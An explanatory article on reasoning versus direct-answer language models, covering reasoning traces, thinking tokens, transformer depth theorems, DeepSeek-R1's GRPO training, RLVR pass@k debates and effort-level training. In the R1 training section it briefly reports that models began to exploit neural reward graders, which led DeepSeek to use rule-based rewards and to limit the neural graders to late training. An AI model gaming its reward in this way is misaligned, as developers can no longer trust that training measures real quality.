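# Reasoning and non-reasoning AI models: what the distinction means and how it affects evaluation

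## What is the difference between a reasoning model and one that answers directly?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. A direct-answer model, or non-reasoning model, has not had this training and starts its answer immediately. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models famous in September 2024, and most leading models of late 2026 write a trace by default.

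Raschka, a machine-learning author, warns in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* against taking "reasoning" literally. The term refers to output text that works through a task step by step, and using it does not imply that the model reasons as people do.

### Tokens in, tokens out

Reasoning models and direct-answer models produce text by the same mechanism. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The technology writer Breunig equates 16,000 tokens with 12,000 words in *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?*, so a token is about three quarters of an English word. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that means "stop".

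A model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, and it uses its own tokens in the same way as the user's. Breunig concludes that a model that writes more before answering is in effect lengthening its own prompt. Let x be the question, r the reasoning trace and a the answer. A direct-answer model samples a from p(a | x), while a reasoning model first samples r from p(r | x) and then a from p(a | x, r). The trace is ordinary generated text, and it affects the answer because the model has it in context when the answer begins.

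To process images, a model needs an extra component, a visual encoder, which cuts the picture into small squares called patches and converts each into a list of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, calls these lists visual tokens. Unlike text tokens, they are not entries in a fixed vocabulary. Another layer, the projection, converts them to the format the language model uses for words, and the software inserts them into the prompt beside the text. The model then predicts text as before.

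Google's open model Gemma 3, for example, converts an image into 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, then averages neighbouring patches to shrink the grid to 16 × 16. The older LLaVA-1.5 takes a smaller image, 336 × 336 pixels, and passes all 576 patches to the language model without averaging them, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Commercial services use similar calculations for billing. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* divides an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into patches of 32 × 32 pixels and multiplies the number of patches by 1.2, which gives 1,229 tokens. Anthropic counts one token for each patch of 28 × 28 pixels, so the same image would use 1,369 tokens if the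 service did not shrink it first.

### One problem, answered twice

Suppose a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a problem from the *Thinking* page of Anthropic's developer documentation. The table shows the two ways of answering it, with the wording shortened.

| Part of the output | Direct answer | Answer after a trace | What the user sees | Graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
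| Reasoning trace | None | Divide 1071 by 462: remainder 147. Divide 462 by 147: remainder 21. Divide 147 by 21: remainder 0. So the divisor is 21. | Depends on the product: all of it, a summary or nothing | Usually not |
| Final answer | 21 | 21 | All of it | Yes |

Both models reach 21 here. The direct-answer model generated "21" from the question alone, while the reasoning model could also use the three remainders it had already written out.

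A direct-answer model may also write out the same divisions in its reply, especially if the user asks for them, but those steps are then part of the answer the user sees. Developers train reasoning models to produce their working in a separate stage, whether or not the user asks for it.

Companies differ in how much of that stage they show the user. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed the whole trace in its chatbot as the model wrote it. Anthropic never returns the raw trace. Developers get a summary instead, though on recent models the field is empty unless they request one. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Reasoning models*, describes a similar arrangement, in which the reasoning tokens are hidden but the customer still pays for them. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of a reply's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, which leaves 162 for the visible part.

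Graders mostly ignore the trace. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), stores the trace and the answer text in separate blocks, as UK AISI's *Reasoning* explains. A typical mathematics test gives full marks for the right number, even if the trace is muddled. A sound trace scores nothing if it runs out of tokens before the model answers. For example, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, gave each model up to 32,768 tokens per problem and marked as wrong any attempt that hit the limit before the trace ended.

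### Three meanings of "thinking tokens"

The phrase "thinking tokens" is confusing because writers use it for the tokens in the trace, the tags around the trace, and certain words inside it.

Companies that sell access to models call the tokens in a model's reasoning trace "thinking tokens" (Google) or "reasoning tokens" (OpenAI). When Google bills for its Gemini models, it adds thinking tokens to output tokens, and it reports the number of thinking tokens in a separate field. This number measures how much text the model generated before answering.

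The tags are a pair of markers, one that opens the trace and one that closes it. They tell software where the trace is, so that it can hide the trace or file it separately. Raschka calls them cosmetic as far as reasoning ability goes. DeepSeek's R1 model uses them because its training included a reward for correct formatting on top of the reward for correct answers (R_total = R_accuracy + R_format), and any other pair of markers would have served. Raschka expects that a developer could train the same model without tags and get similar scores. That is an expert's judgement and not the result of an experiment, but Wang and colleagues have evidence that fits it. They tried a prompting method meant to make models skip the trace. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, went on reasoning anyway: on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, it still wrote an average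 of 7,980 tokens per problem, against 14,142 normally. They concluded that the tags can influence a model's output but cannot reliably control whether it reasons. (Accuracy fell from 73% to 47%, though these runs also had a much tighter limit of 10,000 tokens, so the drop is hard to interpret.)

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "thinking tokens" only for expressions such as "Hmm", "Wait", "So" and "Therefore". At each step of a trace, the researchers estimated how much information the model's internal state carried about the correct answer. The estimate spiked at no more than 5% of steps, mostly on these words. Preventing models from writing them markedly lowered scores on mathematics tests, while blocking the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, made little difference.

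Wang and colleagues ran much the same intervention and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They blocked 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively", in three text models on three sets of competition problems. Traces became 13% to 31% shorter, and accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons. Results were worse on image problems, where Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a small multimodal reasoning model, lost more than seven points on one test. The choice of blocked words may partly explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues did not block "so" or "therefore", which are probably harder to do without in a derivation than "wait".

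Neither experiment shows that "wait" is a sign of reasoning ability, and *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives strong grounds for not treating it as one. The paper examines 18 models that developers had trained purely by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding correct answers, starting from base models that did not use the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 models. One of those 17, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens, although its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. Of 14 models that developers had trained on ready-made reasoning traces, 13 picked up the word. The word therefore comes mostly from the training data, and its presence in a model's output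 is evidence of what the model was trained on but says little about whether it can reason.

### Reasoning and image input are independent

A multimodal model takes in or produces more than text, most often images. Whether a model is a reasoning model depends on what it does before answering. A model can have both properties, just one or neither, and there are well-known examples of every combination.

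| | Answers directly | Writes a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Text only** | Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) |
| **Text and images** | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | QvQ-72B-Preview (Alibaba) |

People nonetheless came to speak of "reasoning versus multimodal" models because of the products on sale in the autumn of 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted images and answered directly. Its new o1-preview and o1-mini wrote reasoning traces but did not accept images at launch, as Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Because no product in this lineup had both features, they looked like alternatives.

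Long reasoning traces appeared first in text models, and developers then extended the method to models with visual encoders, as Wang and colleagues recount. Alibaba released a preview of its text model QwQ in November 2024 and QvQ, which reasons about images, only a month later. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's current models, accepts images and always has reasoning switched on.

The old contrast between "multimodal" and "reasoning" models still misleads when it is used to design a test. Comparing GPT-4o with o1-preview on that basis changes the permitted input, the way of answering and the underlying model all at once, so a difference in score can't be attributed to any one of them.

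### From a prompt to a default

Getting models to write down their steps is an older idea than reasoning models. Qian and colleagues trace it to 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model through explicit intermediate steps. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed in the same year that simply asking a model to think step by step could work comparably well. This technique needs no retraining and still works on direct-answer models. Breunig reports that step-by-step prompting raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.2 by 14% on a benchmark of questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A model prompted this way is still a direct-answer model, because it writes out the steps only when the user asks for them.

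In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason step by step without being prompted to. Breunig cites OpenAI's headline comparison, in which o1 scored six times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics and eight times as high on coding challenges. Because o1 and GPT-4o are different models, these ratios do not isolate the effect of the reasoning trace. The release also introduced reasoning tokens, which users paid for but could not read.

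DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. It was free to try and showed its reasoning traces, and DeepSeek published the training method, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. R1 was a dedicated reasoning model, separate from the company's direct-answer model, DeepSeek-V3. Raschka notes that users could not turn off R1's reasoning and that it wrote at length even in reply to simple prompts.

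Developers soon merged the two products. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, was an early hybrid model, with one set of weights that can run with or without a reasoning trace. Next came effort settings, such as low, medium and high, which influence how much a model reasons. Raschka reports that nearly every flagship model now has them.

By November 2026, reasoning had become the default. According to UK AISI's list of default settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon reason at medium effort, DeepSeek V4 Pro at high, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at its maximum. The main exception is the French developer Mistral, whose Medium 3.5 and Small 4 models don't reason unless someone turns reasoning on. Even when reasoning is on by default, some models skip it if a request looks easy, so not every answer comes with a trace. Testers cannot switch reasoning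 off in GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, so they have no setting that produces direct answers from these models for comparison.

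## Why do intermediate steps improve answers, and how are models trained to write them?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all tokens at once, but it can't start until the layer below it has finished. A model with 60 layers therefore performs 60 consecutive steps to produce a token, however hard the question is.

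Some questions need a longer chain of steps. In the greatest-common-divisor problem from the previous section, the second division can't start until the first has produced its remainder, 147, and larger numbers can need many more divisions. A model that answers at once has to fit that chain, or some shortcut for it, into its layers. A model that writes down the remainder can read it back at the bottom layer and use all 60 layers again for the next token. Over 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain grows from 60 steps to about 60,000. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this the network's effective depth. The argument applies to any text before the answer, so a direct-answer model that shows its working in the reply also gains depth.

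### What the theorems prove

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the extra depth adds by asking which problems a transformer can solve when it can write a given number of intermediate tokens for an input of length n.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve | Cannot track the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles |
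| About log n | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory | Still cannot decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and possibly more | Can track the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Can find the route (about n² tokens are enough) |

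The "cannot" entries depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the next class up. They also assume that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The "can" entries assume a slightly idealised transformer, in which each attention head averages equally over the tokens it selects and the normalisation step is more flexible than usual. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of intermediate tokens would help with, so a very short trace may add little. A more recent overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without intermediate tokens inside TC⁰.

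Feng and colleagues proved similar results for two school-mathematics tasks, evaluating an arithmetic expression and solving a set of linear equations. They did all arithmetic modulo a prime so that every number fits in one token. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail to answer directly once the problems are long enough, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. Yet for any maximum length, a transformer with five layers and a small constant width can write out a correct step-by-step solution to every arithmetic expression up to that length, and four layers are enough for the equations. Both tasks require only a modest amount of arithmetic, but they are hard to answer directly because the work doesn't split well into parallel parts.

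These theorems describe what some setting of the weights could compute. They don't show that training will find those weights, or that the steps in a real model's trace will be correct. They also don't rule out a direct answer to any particular question, because the impossibility results concern inputs that grow without limit, and a large fixed model can solve many short problems without intermediate steps.

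Feng and colleagues tested whether small transformers could learn such solutions, using two mathematics tasks and two standard programming exercises. They trained some models on worked solutions and others on answers alone, with a million examples per dataset. Three-layer models trained on worked solutions were almost perfect on all four tasks. Models trained only on answers mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers, and got worse as the problems grew. Accuracy on arithmetic stayed above 95% even when 30% of the worked solutions used for training lacked a step and contained a wrong token. However, each model learned a single narrow task from a very large number of demonstrations, which is a much easier setting than a general-purpose model faces.

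### What the extra tokens cost

A common estimate is that generating one token takes 2N arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active parameters, because each active parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so generating a token takes about 74 billion operations.

- A 300-token reply costs 300 × 7.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹³ operations.
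- A 12,000-token reply costs 12,000 × 7.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 8.9 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 40 times as many.

Forty separate short replies would use about as many tokens as the long one, but none of them could build on another. This is one reason to compare methods at equal token budgets.

The estimate leaves out the prompt, which the model also has to process at about 2N operations per token. With a 1,000-token prompt, the totals become 1,300 and 13,000 tokens, and the ratio drops from 40 to 10. The estimate also leaves out attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Within the reply alone, this takes about 45,000 comparisons for the short reply and 72 million for the long one, a ratio of 1,600. Time and cost aren't closely proportional to the number of operations, because a model can process a prompt in parallel but has to write its reply one token at a time, and the hardware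 often spends longer fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Nothing so far explains why a model would write useful steps without being asked. Developers train that habit with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which rewards a model when a program can confirm its final answer. Raschka reports that most of today's language models have gone through some form of it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek's version in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each round has four steps:

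1. The model writes 16 separate solutions to the same question.
2. A program checks each one, by comparing the final answer with the known one or, for code, by running tests.
3. The algorithm works out each solution's advantage, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

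Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rare successes are reinforced more strongly than common ones. If all 16 solutions are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

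This algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict rewards. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which takes less computing power. It also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 updates.

The reward is the sum of the accuracy and format rewards from the previous section, weighted equally. Neither depends on whether the reasoning is correct. A solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step gets the same positive advantage as a sound one, so the update reinforces the whole solution, including the faulty step. DeepSeek chose simple rules instead of a neural network that would grade the steps, because a model can learn to exploit such a grader.

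DeepSeek applied this recipe directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and called the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 updates, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its replies also grew much longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. (Later developers charge the model for each token when they train several effort levels.)

Guo and colleagues present the self-checking in these traces as something the model developed by itself. But they report in their appendix that the base model's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI models, and that the base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. R1-Zero may therefore have been reproducing a style already in the base model's training data, which would fit what Kou and colleagues found about the word "wait".

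R1-Zero's traces were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and alternated between fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and reinforcement learning. The table tracks the scores in percent. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on open-ended requests.

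| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, after fine-tuning on thousands of readable traces | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, after fine-tuning on selected outputs and general data | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
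| R1, after reinforcement learning on all kinds of task | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). In the last stage, DeepSeek used neural graders for helpfulness and safety in only the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because the model began to exploit them when training went on longer.

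R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, four points lower on GPQA Diamond, and nine points lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). R1's longer training process mainly improved readability, instruction following and general answers. R1-Zero shows that reinforcement learning alone can produce long, effective traces, at least when the base model has already seen some such traces.

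### Bigger models solve harder problems, but not in fewer tokens

DeepSeek also used R1's output to fine-tune smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, a technique called distillation. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these distilled models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks of adjustable size n: adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets nest properly, deciding whether a string of n binary digits contains an even number of ones, and looking up one entry in a list of n. Each model attempted 100 random problems at each of 12 sizes, up to n = 500.

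For a given model, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially as problems grew:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the starting success rate, p∞ is the level at which it settles (often 50% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing works half the time), and ν sets how large a problem the model can handle. On addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling a model's size multiplied ν by about 1.6. Success would fall exponentially if every step carried the same small risk of a fatal mistake, though the study didn't test that explanation.

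The length of correct outputs grew in proportion to n^α. On the lookup task, α was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made the output 43% to 48% longer, even though the answer is a single entry. Larger models did not reliably write shorter solutions. By the 2N estimate, generating a token with the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 47 times as much compute as with the smallest model, and these results give no sign that shorter outputs offset this difference.

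With only five models, however, the estimate is imprecise. On the lookup task, length scaled as model size to the power −0.03, with a 95% credible interval from −0.32 to 0.25. At the low end of that interval, the largest model would write about 70% less than the smallest. The models also come from two families with different tokenizers, which affects token counts. The results therefore show no clear gain in efficiency, but they don't rule one out.

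Counting failed attempts also changes how efficient models appear. *LARK* (2026) had models write programs for graphics chips together with formal proofs that the programs were correct. GLM 5.3, with 40 billion active parameters, used 466 million input tokens per successful proof. Two smaller models used 3.5 and 4.7 times as many, largely because they failed more often. This is compatible with the result from Laber and colleagues, who measured only the output of correct attempts. A larger model may write as much per correct solution as a smaller one but use fewer tokens on failed attempts.

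### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve problems the base model could not solve, or mainly makes it more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

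*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually surpassed them. The table shows percentage scores from one of the training runs, on Qwen2.5-7B, for competition problems held out of training.

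| Updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with RLVR solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes sampling more efficient but doesn't enable a model to solve problems its base couldn't. In contrast, a model distilled from R1's traces beat its base at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tried, which suggests that it learned new methods from R1. R1 itself was trained with fine-tuning as well as RLVR, so the conclusion about RLVR doesn't directly apply to it.

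One objection is that a model given 256 attempts can guess a right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for most of them. But a sample solution that they print as correct casts doubt on this check. In it, the base model writes 1,924 for a sum that equals 2,024 and 805 for one that equals 905, and it reaches the right answer, 73, only because the two errors cancel. The results on code are harder to dismiss, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

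Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what it means. If a model solves a problem once in 8 attempts, its pass@256 is already practically 100%, so further training on that problem can't raise it. Such training can still make the model's solutions more alike and cause it to fail other problems it used to solve. In their run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Similarly, in the run by Yue and colleagues, most of the gain came in the first 150 updates and most of the loss came later.

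Chen and colleagues also found that during training the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They then trained only on problems with no success in 8 attempts. A model learns nothing from these under standard GRPO, because every advantage is zero, so they changed the rule to penalise the failed solutions. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

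This is good evidence that the decline isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence of new ability. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may only have been very hard. The largest gain from the full version of their method, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, is three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the method's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's.

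Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied the question by intervening during text generation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had raised the pass@1 of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They let the base model write but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%.

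On that evidence, the base model can produce most of a solution and goes wrong at a small number of decisions. Making its likely outputs even more likely wasn't enough to fix this. A sampling method that does so helped a little on the easier MATH-500 problems and gave no consistent benefit on AIME, although it also left more answers unfinished within the 8,192-token limit. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model alone, so most of the gain in accuracy is possible without the loss of variety.

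Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, side with Yue and colleagues, but their results only partly support their title. Training raised pass@1 from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the base model already had the knowledge. The base model's 94.5% supports that for most of the problems, but leaves the question open for those that only the trained model solved. Their better evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. The probes detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at all 13 stages of training, so the model's internal representation of such mistakes had not become noticeably clearer.

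So most of the measured gain in these experiments comes from making the model much more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already find. This is still a large practical improvement, because a correct answer somewhere among 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. It is not yet known whether heavier training would also let models solve problems that the base model can't. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues tested one with 7 billion, and Zhang and colleagues tested none above 8 billion. All of these are far smaller than R1.

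## How is reasoning turned on, off, up or down within one system?

A long reasoning trace is slow and expensive to generate, and many requests don't need one, so most developers let users control how much the system reasons. The control may select a different model, change the prompt, or interrupt the trace partway through. In some products, a router or the model sets the amount of reasoning instead.

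### Two models, or one with a switch

The simplest control is a choice between two models. Users of DeepSeek-R1 who wanted a direct answer had to switch to V3, which had its own weights. The two shared a base model but differed in their later training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 has the same problem.

Alibaba's hybrid model Qwen3 learned both behaviours in four stages of training after the base model, as Raschka describes:

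1. Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.
3. Fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without traces, which Alibaba calls Thinking Mode Fusion.
4. Reinforcement learning on general tasks, which reinforces both formats.

The third stage trains the model to switch between thinking and non-thinking modes. In the thinking examples, the reply has a reasoning trace between an opening and a closing marker, then the answer. In the non-thinking examples, there is nothing between the markers, and a short answer follows. A flag in the user's message indicates which format to use.

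Users can then turn reasoning off in two ways. They can type the flag, and the model normally writes the empty block itself, though this isn't guaranteed. Or they can change a setting in the software, which then writes the empty block at the start of the reply, and the model continues from there. Because the trace is already closed, the model goes straight to the answer, though it can still write out its working there. With GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the reply instead starts with only the closing marker.

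The two modes of a hybrid model can differ greatly in cost. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), a benchmark on programming neural networks through their weights, tested Qwen3.8-27B in both modes. With thinking on, the model wrote 234,000 output tokens per run, which cost $0.83. With thinking off, it wrote 23,000 tokens, which cost $0.18, and took about a ninth of the time.

Alibaba has switched back and forth between hybrid and separate models. After the hybrid Qwen3, it released separate thinking and "instruct" (direct-answer) models, but Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 can again run in either mode. A developer can tune each separate model for one way of answering, while a hybrid needs only one set of weights in memory.

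### How a model learns what "low" and "high" mean

An effort level has to influence the trace's length, which an empty block can't do. The level is usually set by a line in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, for example, the line sets reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The same line would have little effect on a model that wasn't trained to respond to it.

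Raschka describes two ways to teach this. A developer can fine-tune the model on examples that pair each level with a trace of suitable length, or use reinforcement learning with a penalty for length that is heavier at lower levels. A simple reward of the second kind would be:

reward = c − λ(e) · L

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the length in thousands of tokens, and λ(e) is the penalty per thousand tokens at effort level e. Suppose a model can solve a problem in two ways. The short solution takes 1,000 tokens and is right 60% of the time, while the long one takes 8,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time.

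| Effort | Price per 1,000 tokens | Short solution, average reward | Long solution, average reward | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | Short |
| High | 0.01 | 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 | 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82 | Long |

The long solution's accuracy is 0.30 higher, but it uses 7,000 more tokens, so the two solutions score the same when the length penalty is about 0.043 per 1,000 tokens. Training therefore pushes the same weights towards short solutions when the prompt asks for low effort and long ones when it asks for high effort.

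The formula and its numbers are illustrative, because developers have not published their exact formulas. OpenAI has not explained how it trained the levels in gpt-oss or GPT-5.6, and the open-model developers that describe their methods omit details such as the size of the penalty.

Even this simple version has side effects. If two solutions are both sure to be right, the shorter one earns more reward under any token penalty, but at high effort the incentive to be brief is weak, because 1,000 unnecessary tokens lower the reward by only a hundredth of the value of a right answer. If both are likely to be wrong, the shorter one still earns more, so a high penalty can teach a model to stop early on hard problems.

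Moonshot AI ran into a related problem with Kimi K2.5. Raschka reports that a model trained with a fixed token budget can get so used to short solutions that it benefits less from extra tokens later. Moonshot therefore alternated between training with and without a budget, and applied the budget only to problems the model already solved often enough. In a test on an earlier Kimi model, this cut token use by 25% to 30% with little change in scores.

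Measurements of finished models suggest that the push towards brevity is weak at high effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels in eight models on mathematics, science and agent tasks. Even on tasks that a model solved at every level, where extra effort couldn't add successes, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. They conclude that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than like a budget that the model adjusts to the task's difficulty.

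### Inkling, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

The training of Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, comes closest to the formula above. During reinforcement learning, the developers stated an effort level in each training example's system message and set the penalty per token to match. Raschka reports that they collected more than 30 million attempts this way.

Inkling's effort setting is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Thinking Machines' developer page *Thinking effort* suggests 0.3 for low, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for high, the default. Higher values generally produce more reasoning, but they don't guarantee a longer reply or a better answer to any particular question. Setting it to 0 discourages reasoning but doesn't rule it out.

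DeepSeek V4 has three modes: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialist models for these modes, each with its own length penalty and context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Raschka notes that Think Max had a lighter length penalty and a longer context window than Think High. Think Max also adds a system instruction to use "absolute maximum" effort and write down every step, including rejected ideas. The same instruction would not have the same effect on another model, because DeepSeek trained this one to respond to it.

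DeepSeek then combined the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. When it distilled R1 into smaller models, those models had imitated R1's finished outputs. Here the student writes the text and the teachers supply the corrections:

1. The student model writes a reply to a training prompt.
2. For each position in that reply, a specialist computes its own probabilities for the next token.
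3. An update moves the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's.

With specialists E₁ to E_N, the quantity that training minimises is

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities π_θ are from those of specialist Eᵢ, and the weight wᵢ reflects the specialist's importance. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, including specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Raschka points out that its report doesn't give enough detail to work out which teacher taught which mode. *ORBIT* (2026), a research paper from January, proposes a similar method, with one policy for each effort level and a final distillation into a single model.

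Moonshot's Kimi K3 also learned from specialists, but with a different penalty. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in three domains (general tasks, agent tasks and coding) at several effort levels. Raschka explains that the researchers first estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a right answer within the budget earned +1 and a wrong one 0, while any reply over the budget earned −1. They trained a max-effort specialist with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to train the high-effort and low-effort ones. Three levels in each of three domains made nine specialists, and genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives the same count. Moonshot distilled all nine into one model, and an instruction in the prompt now selects the level.

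This rule gives the same winners in the example, but for a different reason. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the short solution earns 0.60 on average and the long one earns −1 even when it is right. With a budget of 10,000, the long solution wins by 0.90 to 0.60. Unlike a per-token penalty, the rule doesn't reward saving tokens within the budget, since a right answer of 500 tokens and one of 1,900 both earn +1. It also gives a wrong answer within the budget a higher score than a right one that exceeds it.

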